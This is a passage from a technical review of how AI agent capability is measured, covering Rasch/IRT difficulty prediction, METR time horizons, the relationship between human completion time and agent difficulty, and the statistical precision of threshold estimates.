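For a new task, the predictor computes the features and applies the weights. The Rasch formula then turns the predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability into a chance of success.

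Ge and colleagues also split each agent's ability into two parts:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

This lets them link benchmarks that have few agents in common, because the same language models and scaffolds often appear in different combinations. It also lets them make predictions for a combination that nobody has run.

The table compares the AUC of their best predictor with that of a baseline and an oracle. For new tasks, the baseline uses the agent's average success rate; for new pairings, the task's; and for new benchmarks, the language model's. The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it has to predict, so its AUC is the highest such a model could reach.

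| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Model–scaffold pairing | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Model–scaffold pairing | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
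| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predictions for new pairings are nearly as good as the oracle's because other agents' results have established how difficult the tasks are. New tasks are harder to predict. The predictor closes just over half of the gap between baseline and oracle on SWE-bench Verified, but less than a third on Terminal-Bench. For a new benchmark, it closes less than 40% of the gap, and Ge and colleagues call the result a coarse first estimate.

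Ge and colleagues lost little accuracy by splitting each agent's ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. When they hid individual results and predicted them, the AUC was at most 0.005 lower than with a separate ability for every agent. The split assumes that a good scaffold helps every language model equally, but Zhang and colleagues had objected that scaffolds suit some models better than others. Ge and colleagues expect the assumption to weaken as developers train models together with their own scaffolds. Their ranking of scaffolds is also uncertain, because 46 of the 72 appear only once, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the language model's.

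The predictor can't estimate the ability of a language model it has never seen, so it is more useful for new tasks than for new models. For a new pairing of a known model and scaffold, it gives an adaptive test a starting estimate of the agent's ability. On SWE-bench Verified, these estimates were off by 0.79 units on average before the agent had attempted any tasks. A test that chose tasks at random needed about ten tasks to match that accuracy, but the advantage of starting with an estimate had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

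The predictor also does better with information that takes more work to produce. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on the issue alone gave an AUC of 0.786. Adding the codebase raised it to 0.797, the tests to 0.833, and the reference solution to 0.845. On GSO, the solution made the largest difference, but it isn't available until someone has solved the task.

The number of lines changed in a repair is a simpler measure, but a limited guide to difficulty. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) examined runs of six language models on SWE-bench Verified and found that accuracy was more closely related to how often an agent read and analyzed code than to how many lines it edited. However, testers can only count those reading and analysis steps after a run.

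The predictor may be learning, in part, to recognize unfair tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. A predictor trained on agents' failures will tend to rate such tasks as hard.

### Seventeen benchmarks and a stricter score

Krsteski and Meyer tested whether difficulty prediction works beyond code. Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including mathematics, web navigation and office work. They argue that AUC makes poor predictors look good. A predictor will usually assign a higher chance of success to a strong agent's successful attempt than to a weak agent's failed one, even if it uses no information about the tasks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. The latent difficulties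 reached only 0.937.

The criticism is right, but it doesn't invalidate the earlier results. The baseline that Ge and colleagues used for new tasks also ignores differences between tasks, and its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same, at 0.718. The rise to 0.841 therefore reflects real information about difficulty, though 0.841 on its own makes the result look better than it is.

Krsteski and Meyer instead used rank correlation to measure how well the predicted order of tasks within each benchmark matched the order of their latent difficulties. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

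| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy was the best single type of information for predicting difficulty. It measures how uncertain a small language model, Qwen3-8B, is about each next token in the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes about a task. Summaries of how this uncertainty changed along the text predicted difficulty better than its average alone.

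Even the combined features predict difficulty poorly on a new benchmark. In a separate comparison of regression methods, the best method ordered about 60% of task pairs from an unseen benchmark correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Random forests, a more flexible method, had the highest correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on unseen ones (0.130), probably because it had learned patterns specific to the benchmarks in its training data.

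Benchmarks may differ too much in what they demand. The blog post *What Do Agentic SWE Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026) summarizes a study by Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan of 14,922 agent runs on five coding benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the study's three measures of task demands. If coding benchmarks differ that much, a predictor trained on them is unlikely to rank web-navigation tasks well.

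Krsteski and Meyer's predictor rated two repairs to the Django web framework as almost exactly average in difficulty for SWE-bench Verified, but agents succeeded in 9% of attempts at one and 72% at the other. OpenAI had found that the first task's description omitted necessary information and that models had probably seen the second in training. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using such gaps between predicted and actual difficulty to find faulty tasks. This could help choose tasks to inspect, but a predictor this weak will also be far off on many sound tasks, and two examples are too few to tell how often a large gap means a fault.

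### A perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

A predictor could rank every task correctly and still put an agent's threshold in the wrong place. This would happen, for example, if an agent had an ability of 1, the slope were 1, and the predictor rated every task one unit too hard.

| Actual difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
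| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 27% |
| 3 | 4 | 12% |

The rank correlation is 1. The AUC also matches that of the correct difficulties, because adding one unit to every task's difficulty lowers every predicted chance of success without changing their order. But a tester who plotted the agent's results against the predicted difficulties would read off a threshold of 2 instead of 1. On METR's logarithmic scale of human time, an error of one unit would turn a two-hour horizon into nearly five and a half hours.

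Random errors instead flatten the success curve, because they mix easy and hard tasks at each predicted level. Errors with a standard deviation of two units would reduce a slope of 1 to about 0.6. If the errors averaged zero at every predicted level, the 50% threshold would stay in place, but the 80% threshold would move from 1.4 to about 2.2 units below the agent's ability.

Neither of the two studies of agents measured the constant error. Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties within each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training their predictor, so it can't be used to judge whether a new benchmark is harder than an old one. Such differences can be large. When Ge and colleagues placed their four benchmarks on one scale, the average GSO task was 3.8 units harder than the average SWE-bench Verified task. An agent with a 50% chance of solving the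 average SWE-bench Verified task would have about a 2% chance of solving the average GSO task. Their predictor for new benchmarks does estimate the overall level of difficulty, but they scored it only by AUC, which isn't affected by a constant error. Zhou and colleagues did measure calibration, though mostly on single questions.

A few agent runs can correct much of a constant error in predicted difficulty. Suppose a designer picks 20 new tasks that an agent of known ability is predicted to have a 50% chance of passing, and the agent passes only five. A 25% success rate corresponds to tasks 1.1 units above the agent's ability, so the designer should raise the predicted difficulties by about that much. The standard error of this correction is about half a unit, even before allowing for random errors in the predictions, so a designer who needs a precise threshold will have to run more tasks.

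## Where the measures of difficulty agree and disagree

METR's tasks have both human times and results from many agents. Across the full range, from seconds to many hours, tasks that take people longer are generally harder for agents. This relationship is weaker over narrower ranges and outside software. People's judgments of difficulty have a mixed record.

### Turning agents' results into human times

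Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted one two-parameter model to results from five benchmarks: METR's original 170 tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations). Their response matrix had results in 51% of its cells. Using METR's tasks alone, they then plotted the logarithm of human time against latent difficulty and fitted a straight line:

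ln(human time) = intercept + slope × difficulty

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so four units separate a ten-minute task from one that takes over four hours.

A tester can use this line to estimate how long a human would need for a task that nobody has timed. The tester fits the task's difficulty from agents' results and reads off the matching time. Liu, Gala and colleagues checked such estimates on two benchmarks that had some record of human time. They also tried estimates based on raw success rates, and asked two language models to guess the times from the task descriptions.

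| Basis of the estimate | SWE-bench Verified: tasks in the right time band | Cybench: tasks within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent difficulty | 41.6% | 12 of 13 |
| Raw success rate | 38.6% | 2 of 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro's guess | 36.0% | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-5.2's guess | 6.6% | 1 of 13 |

The Cybench result is weaker than it looks, with an R² of only 0.45. It covers only 13 of the benchmark's 40 tasks and leaves out every task that no model solved, although estimates are most needed for long, unsolved tasks. The recorded times are those of the fastest contest team, whereas the line is based mostly on individuals' average times, so the close match may be partly luck.

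On SWE-bench Verified, always guessing the most common band, 15 minutes to an hour, would have been right for 52% of tasks. The estimates agreed with the developers' labels somewhat more than chance would predict, with a weighted kappa of 0.23, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They tended to be too short, and were right for 77% of the tasks labeled under 15 minutes but only 18% of those labeled 15 minutes to an hour. Agents seem to find these repairs easier than the human times suggest, perhaps because language models saw some of them in training.

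The benchmarks also have few models in common. Only six language models had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and only GPT-4o had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. Liu, Gala and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in their study, at about two hours. That estimate used only SWE-bench Verified, because the model had no results on the other four benchmarks. METR estimated 320 minutes, with a 95% interval starting at 170.

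The R² on METR's tasks is high largely because the tasks' human times vary so widely. If those times had a standard deviation of four doublings, time might account for 81% of the variation in difficulty. With the same scatter, time would account for only about 26% among tasks spread evenly between 15 minutes and four hours on a logarithmic scale. Human time can therefore separate a one-minute task from a ten-hour one very well and still be a poor guide to which of two one-hour tasks is harder.

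### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A straight line also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalyzed METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks, using results from 26 language models. Their fullest model sets a task's difficulty to

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is a smooth curve that never decreases. Tasks that are near-copies of each other share a family effect, and the task effect is what remains. Success then follows the Rasch formula, adjusted because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way.

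The fitting program uses the current curve to help estimate every task's difficulty and every agent's ability, refits the curve to those estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. To find an agent's time horizon, Nguyen and Fithian take the difficulty at which the agent has an even chance of success and use the curve to convert that difficulty into human time.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite was hardly more difficult for agents than a 3-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian say that difficulty in a flat stretch may simply be hard to predict, or that some feature other than human time may predict it better.

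The flat stretch changes what a rise in time horizon means. Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.3 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 2 units between 30 minutes and five hours, and that the slope is 1.

| Rise in horizon | Gain in ability required | Success rate on the longer tasks before the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.3 | 43% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2.0 | 12% |

Both rises are tenfold, so they cover the same distance on METR's plot, and both end with a 50% success rate on the longer tasks. But before the first rise, the agent could already do almost half of those tasks. Horizons in the flat stretch are also more sensitive to errors in estimated ability. In this example, overestimating an agent's ability by 0.1 would more than double a horizon in the flat stretch but add only about 12% to one in the steeper part.

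A flexible curve can fit noise, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They kept each family within one group so that no model was fitted to near-copies of the tasks it was tested on.

They scored the predictions in four ways. The log and Brier scores measure how close the predicted chances were to the results. The other two assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalizing failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. With three ways of weighting the families, this made 12 comparisons. The full model and a simpler one with the same kind of curve both beat the straight line in all 12.

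This is good evidence for the bend, but weaker than 12 independent wins would be, because all the comparisons use the same results. Most of the improvement in fit came from GPT-4-era language models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curved and straight fits are nearly the same. The flat stretch therefore matters more for interpreting the history of time horizons than for measuring current agents.

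This also limits how well latent difficulty can predict human time. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally hard for agents, agents' results can't be used to tell them apart. The times that Liu, Gala and colleagues inferred for SWE-bench Verified centered on roughly 4 to 15 minutes, within this range, which may help explain why so many tasks were assigned to the wrong time band.

### Abilities that almost reproduce METR's plot

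Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the agents' fitted abilities without converting them to human time, only shifting and stretching the scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996), and closer than when they compared METR's horizons with the ones from their own curve.

This happens because an agent's estimated ability depends on its results across the whole suite, while the curve departs from a straight line over only part of it. METR's straight-line method therefore estimates ability well even where it converts ability to minutes badly. Someone who doubts that an agent had a ten-minute horizon can still trust METR's plot to show how that agent's ability on METR's tasks compared with the others'.

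The coincidence would not hold if the curve bent more strongly. The suite's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could be unusually flat or steep beyond that. A straight-line fit would not show the change. They recommend that anyone who uses human time to measure difficulty should check how strongly time predicts difficulty, and whether the same ratio of times corresponds to the same change in difficulty throughout the range.

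### Human time outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the first of these checks to other kinds of tasks. It measured how much an agent's odds of failure rise when task length doubles. On METR's suite, the odds rise about 1.8-fold. METR treated a rise below 1.28-fold as too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

Task length, measured by how long humans take, predicted success even more strongly on LiveCodeBench, which consists of competitive programming problems. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, length seemed to matter for GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human time can stop predicting success as a benchmark saturates, because the best models do about as well on its long questions as on its short ones.

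The relationship was weakest for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR then ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling of that length lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

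These lengths do not measure human time, however, because a person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in a few minutes. METR found no data on how long people take. The result shows that the length of the material is a bad substitute for human time, but not whether human time would be a better measure of difficulty. Price was also a poor substitute on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job did not significantly predict whether the model o1 could complete it.

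Even where human time predicts success within a domain, tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty between domains. Leading models in early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics, science questions and programming, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in operating a computer through its screen. METR had to estimate many of the human times, and for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld it also had to assume the slope. These weaknesses make the size of the gap uncertain but probably don't account for all of it. OSWorld's designers had traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can cause failure on a task of any length.

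Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 computer-use tasks, with annotators' estimates of how long each takes a person. It counts a task as hard for agents if five models' average partial score was below 0.3. By that standard, 76% of tasks over two hours were hard, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and two hours and 44% of those under 30 minutes. Only 11% of the shortest group were easy, with an average score above 0.7. One task includes a pop-up window that keeps moving, which a person can close without trouble, but the close button has shifted by the time an agent clicks where it last saw it.

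Long tasks were still reliably hard. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take humans under 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take over 163 minutes. In computer use, then, a long human time is good evidence that a task is hard for an agent, but many tasks that are quick for humans are hard for agents too. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

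Human time can be a misleading measure of difficulty within machine learning too. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, each with five pass marks, and had four language models estimate how long a researcher would need to reach each mark. GPT-5's time horizon was shorter at the high marks, but it would have been the same at every mark if equal human time meant equal difficulty. The author suggests that some tasks take people a long time because they require a lot of routine code, which agents write easily, while others take as long because they depend on an insight.

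Errors in the estimated times could also produce this pattern. For the three tasks the author also estimated, the language models' estimates were about three times the author's at the lowest mark and eight times at the highest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also overestimated human times on Cybench, so a horizon based on language models' estimates is likely to be too long.

### What else makes a task hard

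Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how much an agent must find out along the way. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) separates the work in command-line tasks from their depth. Work is the number of operations, which the paper estimates from the length of the reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one output before choosing the next command. Writing 50 unrelated settings files is a lot of work but can take a single turn, while repairing a server can take many turns if each fault appears only after the previous repair.

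To measure a task's depth, they told two language models that they had a limited number of turns, from 1 to 80, and recorded the smallest limit under which either model passed. They compared depth with other agents' pass rates on 105 tasks from two collections that people had written or reviewed. Among tasks with similar amounts of work, deeper ones had lower pass rates, with a rank correlation of −0.31 overall and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. Tasks high in both work and depth were clearly harder than the rest, but tasks high in only one were not.

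Once depth was known, the number of turns an agent took without a limit did not improve prediction. Many benchmarks report this number as a task's length, but it depends on the agent's habits as well as the task. Huang and colleagues have little data on very deep tasks, since only 11 of the 105 needed five or more turns, and their method gives no depth for a task that neither model can pass.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents scored lowest on tasks that required them to infer something unstated, keep track of many items, settle conflicts between sources or notice that the situation had changed. For example, agents working on a purchase order kept following an early instruction after a later message had replaced it.

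No single feature predicts difficulty in every environment. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found that they succeeded less often on tasks with longer reference solutions, though this doesn't show that length caused the failures. *Timeline-Bench* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to people's votes on agents' video editing and found that neither the descriptions of tasks nor the skills they required predicted difficulty within a collection. With 56 tasks, it could have missed a modest effect. For now, features such as depth are more useful for explaining failures in one kind of environment than for placing tasks from different environments on a common scale.

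### Human ratings of difficulty

Teachers and experts often rate difficulty without timing anyone. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compares such ratings with latent difficulty on six well-known question sets. It estimates latent difficulty by fitting the Rasch model to public results from more than 4,000 language models per set. The human measures include school grade, experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, and the number of reasoning steps in a solution.

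Most of the correlations with difficulty were close to zero, and some were negative. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in a set of school mathematics problems. Neither measure was dependable, since the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps in the competition problems and −0.28 for answer length in a set of questions from many academic subjects.

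Noise in the latent difficulties is an unlikely explanation. Kordi and colleagues tested newer models that were not used in the fit, and the models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. Even small groups of models can give fairly stable difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used only 12 models on benchmarks without agents, and dropping any one model left the new difficulties correlated with the old at about 0.91 or higher. That is a lenient test, since 11 of the 12 models stayed the same.

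These findings don't contradict METR's, because none of the human measures recorded how long people took. School grade, for instance, reflects when schools teach a topic, which matters little for a language model trained on textbooks for every grade. The questions also take far less work than most agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the task writers rated difficulty, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between those ratings and agents' pass rates. In other collections, where language models labeled difficulty while generating the tasks, the correlations were only −0.07 to −0.11.

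### Choosing a measure when they conflict

Latent ability is safer than time horizon for ranking agents because it needs no assumption about how human time relates to difficulty. The choice hardly matters on METR's suite, where the two measures give almost the same results. It matters more on a mixture of benchmarks, where the quality of the links between benchmarks limits how reliable the ranking can be.

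Human time is better for explaining how large a job an agent can do, because a latent difficulty of 3 means nothing outside the test. It is most dependable for software tasks that take between about 30 minutes and eight hours, where difficulty rises steadily and METR has timed people on many of them. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are best treated as a single level. Above eight hours, most of the times are estimates. A horizon measured on software should not be applied to computer use, where an agent may fail at things a person does in seconds.

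When human time and latent difficulty conflict on a single task, agents' results better predict whether a similar agent will succeed. The human time still indicates how much labor a success would save. A large conflict is also a reason to inspect the task for faults, as is a large gap between predicted and actual difficulty.

Before any agent has attempted a task, its human author's difficulty rating is a reasonable starting point. Difficulty labels that a language model assigned while generating the task are little better than none. A language model's estimates of how long tasks take people may rank the tasks usefully, but testers should check those estimates against at least a few timed human attempts before reporting a horizon based on them.

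## How precisely a difficulty threshold can be located

A threshold is estimated from a limited number of tasks, and only a few of them are close enough to the threshold to help locate it. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's threshold runs from about two hours to eight, even though METR tested the agent on 228 tasks. Sampling error accounts for some of that width. Other errors, such as fitting a curve of the wrong shape or using inaccurate human completion times, can shift the estimate without widening the interval.

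### Ten tasks near the threshold

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks close to its threshold, with a 50% chance on each. The standard error of its success rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

or 16 percentage points. How much this matters for the time horizon depends on how steeply success falls with difficulty. On METR's success curve, a small change in the logarithm of the horizon changes the success rate near the threshold by a quarter of the slope times that change. GPT-5's slope is about 0.82, so the error in the logarithm is 0.158 / (0.82 / 4) ≈ 0.77. Since e^0.77 is about 2.2, the horizon is typically off by a factor of 2.2 in one direction or the other. The 95% interval around an estimate of 137 minutes would run from half an hour to ten hours.

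Adding tasks reduces the error slowly. Forty tasks near the threshold would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.5, and reducing it to 10% would take more than 600 tasks. The error is larger when the curve is flatter. At a slope of 0.6, ten tasks leave a typical error of a factor of 2.9.

METR's first suite was close to this example. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, where the leading agents' horizons lay during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours. There were six tasks in that range, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so the low estimate may reflect a weakness in cybersecurity more than trouble with long tasks.

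Tasks far from the threshold also affect the estimate, but only because the tester assumes a shape for the curve. One commenter on the post estimated horizons from nearby tasks alone and got somewhat wider intervals. Adding long tasks is a safer way to gain precision than relying on an assumed curve. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed from 1.8–20.4 hours to 2.8–12.2 hours.

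A comparison of two agents can be more precise than the estimate of either agent's threshold. Suppose both agents pass the same 50 tasks out of 100 and both fail the same 40, while A passes nine of the remaining ten and B passes the other one. Their success rates are 59% and 51%, each with a standard error of five points, so their intervals overlap heavily. But if the agents were equally able, they would split those ten tasks at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time. METR computes each agent's interval separately, so two overlapping intervals on its plot don't show that the agents are equally good.

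### Why repeated runs help so little

Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task are far from independent, so they add less information than their number suggests. If METR's standard kind of success curve were correct and runs were independent, the agent would pass every run or fail every run in about 60% of agent-task pairs. In METR's data, this happens in 83% of pairs.

GPT-5, which had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, shows what this costs. If those tasks are coin flips and the rest are split evenly between certain passes and certain failures, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about two-thirds. The number of independent results that n runs of a task are worth is

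n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

so six runs are worth about 1.4.

| Runs | Typical error in horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 tasks, once each | factor of 2.2 |
| 10 tasks, six times each | factor of 1.9 |
| 10 tasks, any number of times | factor of 1.9 |
| 60 tasks, once each | factor of 1.4 |

Nguyen and Fithian's model and METR's bootstrap both account for this correlation. Treating 60 runs of ten tasks as 60 independent results would give an interval that is much too narrow.

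### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

A March 2026 research note from METR recalculates time horizons under different assumptions. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, because the assumptions most affect estimates for agents near the top of the task suite. The standard method gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes.

In one recalculation, METR counted every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This lowered the agent's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though it made the agent's record strictly better.

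METR's success curve becomes flatter when agents occasionally fail very short tasks, because a steeper curve would predict near-certain success on them. Suppose an agent passes 90% of a group of one-minute tasks. Under METR's fitting rule, a curve that predicts 99.9% success on them scores about as badly as one that predicts 50%. The fit therefore favors a flatter curve, which predicts more failures on short tasks.

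For a strong agent, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon, because most tasks in the suite are shorter than that horizon and the data constrain the curve mainly at those shorter lengths. If an agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at eight hours with a slope of 1, and at 14.5 hours with a slope of 0.7. A flatter curve tends to shorten the 80% horizon. In METR's experiment, removing the failures on easy tasks nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

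A mistake in METR's program also made every curve slightly too flat. Until March 3, 2026, the program subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared slope. Statisticians often use such penalties to keep estimates from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR tried several ways of making the fit less sensitive, such as capping predicted success at 99.5% or using a single slope for all agents. The single slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with their own tests, in which the single slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. A separate slope for each agent seems to add more noise than information because so few tasks are near each agent's threshold. With the single slope, Opus 4.6's estimated threshold is about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

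### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve is a convenient choice with no theory of failure behind it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that does have one. It gives the agent the same chance of failing for each minute of work the task would take a person:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon, which works like a half-life. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h and a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The formula also gives the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

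Ord's evidence was that this curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 25% of its 50% horizon, which Ord judged close enough to the curve's predicted 32% given the noise. The ratio is lower for later agents, at 18% for GPT-5 and about 10% for Opus 4.6, although the flattening caused by failures on easy tasks explains part of that drop. With a single slope for all agents, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 19%.

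Ord has since changed his mind. According to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, agents do better than the half-life curve predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines last, allows for this with one more number, k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. GPT-5's published 50% and 80% horizons imply a k of about 0.67. The table compares the three curves for GPT-5, all with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

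| | Constant failure rate | Weibull | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 5-minute tasks | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| Success on 25-minute tasks | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Success on 24-hour tasks | 0.1% | 4% | 13% |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

METR found that its own curve and the Weibull curve predicted held-out results about equally well. The two curves are nearly identical over most of the range where data are plentiful, but they differ threefold on day-long tasks, where data are scarce. A fitted curve's predictions of success far beyond an agent's horizon therefore depend mainly on the choice of formula.

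The failure rate can fall even if agents don't get more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half a half-life of eight hours. After two hours of work, the agent has not yet failed in 6% of attempts at the first group and 84% at the second. Nearly all the surviving attempts are on easier tasks, so the overall failure rate drops even though each task's failure rate is constant. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper, and GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others of the same length, which fits this explanation well. Ord also noticed that METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, with a success rate above 20% at 12 hours instead of the predicted 6% or so. Mixing people of different ability could also explain that result.

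### Five tasks that moved a horizon by hours

About 15% of METR's suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most agents' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed, and it did much better than Opus 4.5 on three others.

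METR thinks the scores are real, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at making programs run better, which is what RE-Bench tests. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. If the scores are real, leaving the tasks out would be no more correct than keeping them in. Either way, five tasks that test one skill raised the estimated horizon by almost five hours.

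### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's human completion time as exact. From tasks with several successful attempts, METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times fall within a factor of three of the task's true time. Averaging four attempts reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.5. The typical error is nearly a factor of three when a researcher had to guess the time.

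Errors in the recorded task times can make a strong agent look more capable than it is. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the list. A strong agent that passes these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Random errors also flatten the success curve, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon.

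METR made a rough check by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. Recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons don't depend entirely on a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

A more ambitious method, SIMEX, adds random errors to the human times, measures how the horizon changes as the errors grow, and extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizon for error-free times. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The horizons in the first column were worked back from METR's percentages.

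| Success curve | Unadjusted | Adjusted for errors | Adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Standard, capped at 99.5% | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Same slope for all agents | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

After the adjustment, the four curves agree to within about an hour, so a large part of their disagreement came from how each responds to errors in the human times. The adjusted figures are still rough. When METR added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more than doubled. METR can't rule out that the right correction is zero or as large as 60%.

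Counting people's failed attempts, a correction missing from METR's note, has the opposite effect. It raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 29, 2026. If the two effects simply multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 10 or 11 hours, close to its original estimate.

The same reanalysis distinguishes between errors in task times that vary by task and errors that all tasks share. Allowing for the first kind widens the confidence intervals by only 14%, because times that are too long on some tasks partly offset times that are too short on others. Shared errors don't offset each other. If METR's testers as a group were slower or faster than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and adding tasks would not help. The ratio between two agents' horizons would hardly change,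 so this error matters little for comparing agents but a great deal for judging whether an agent can do a day's work.

### Near the top of the suite

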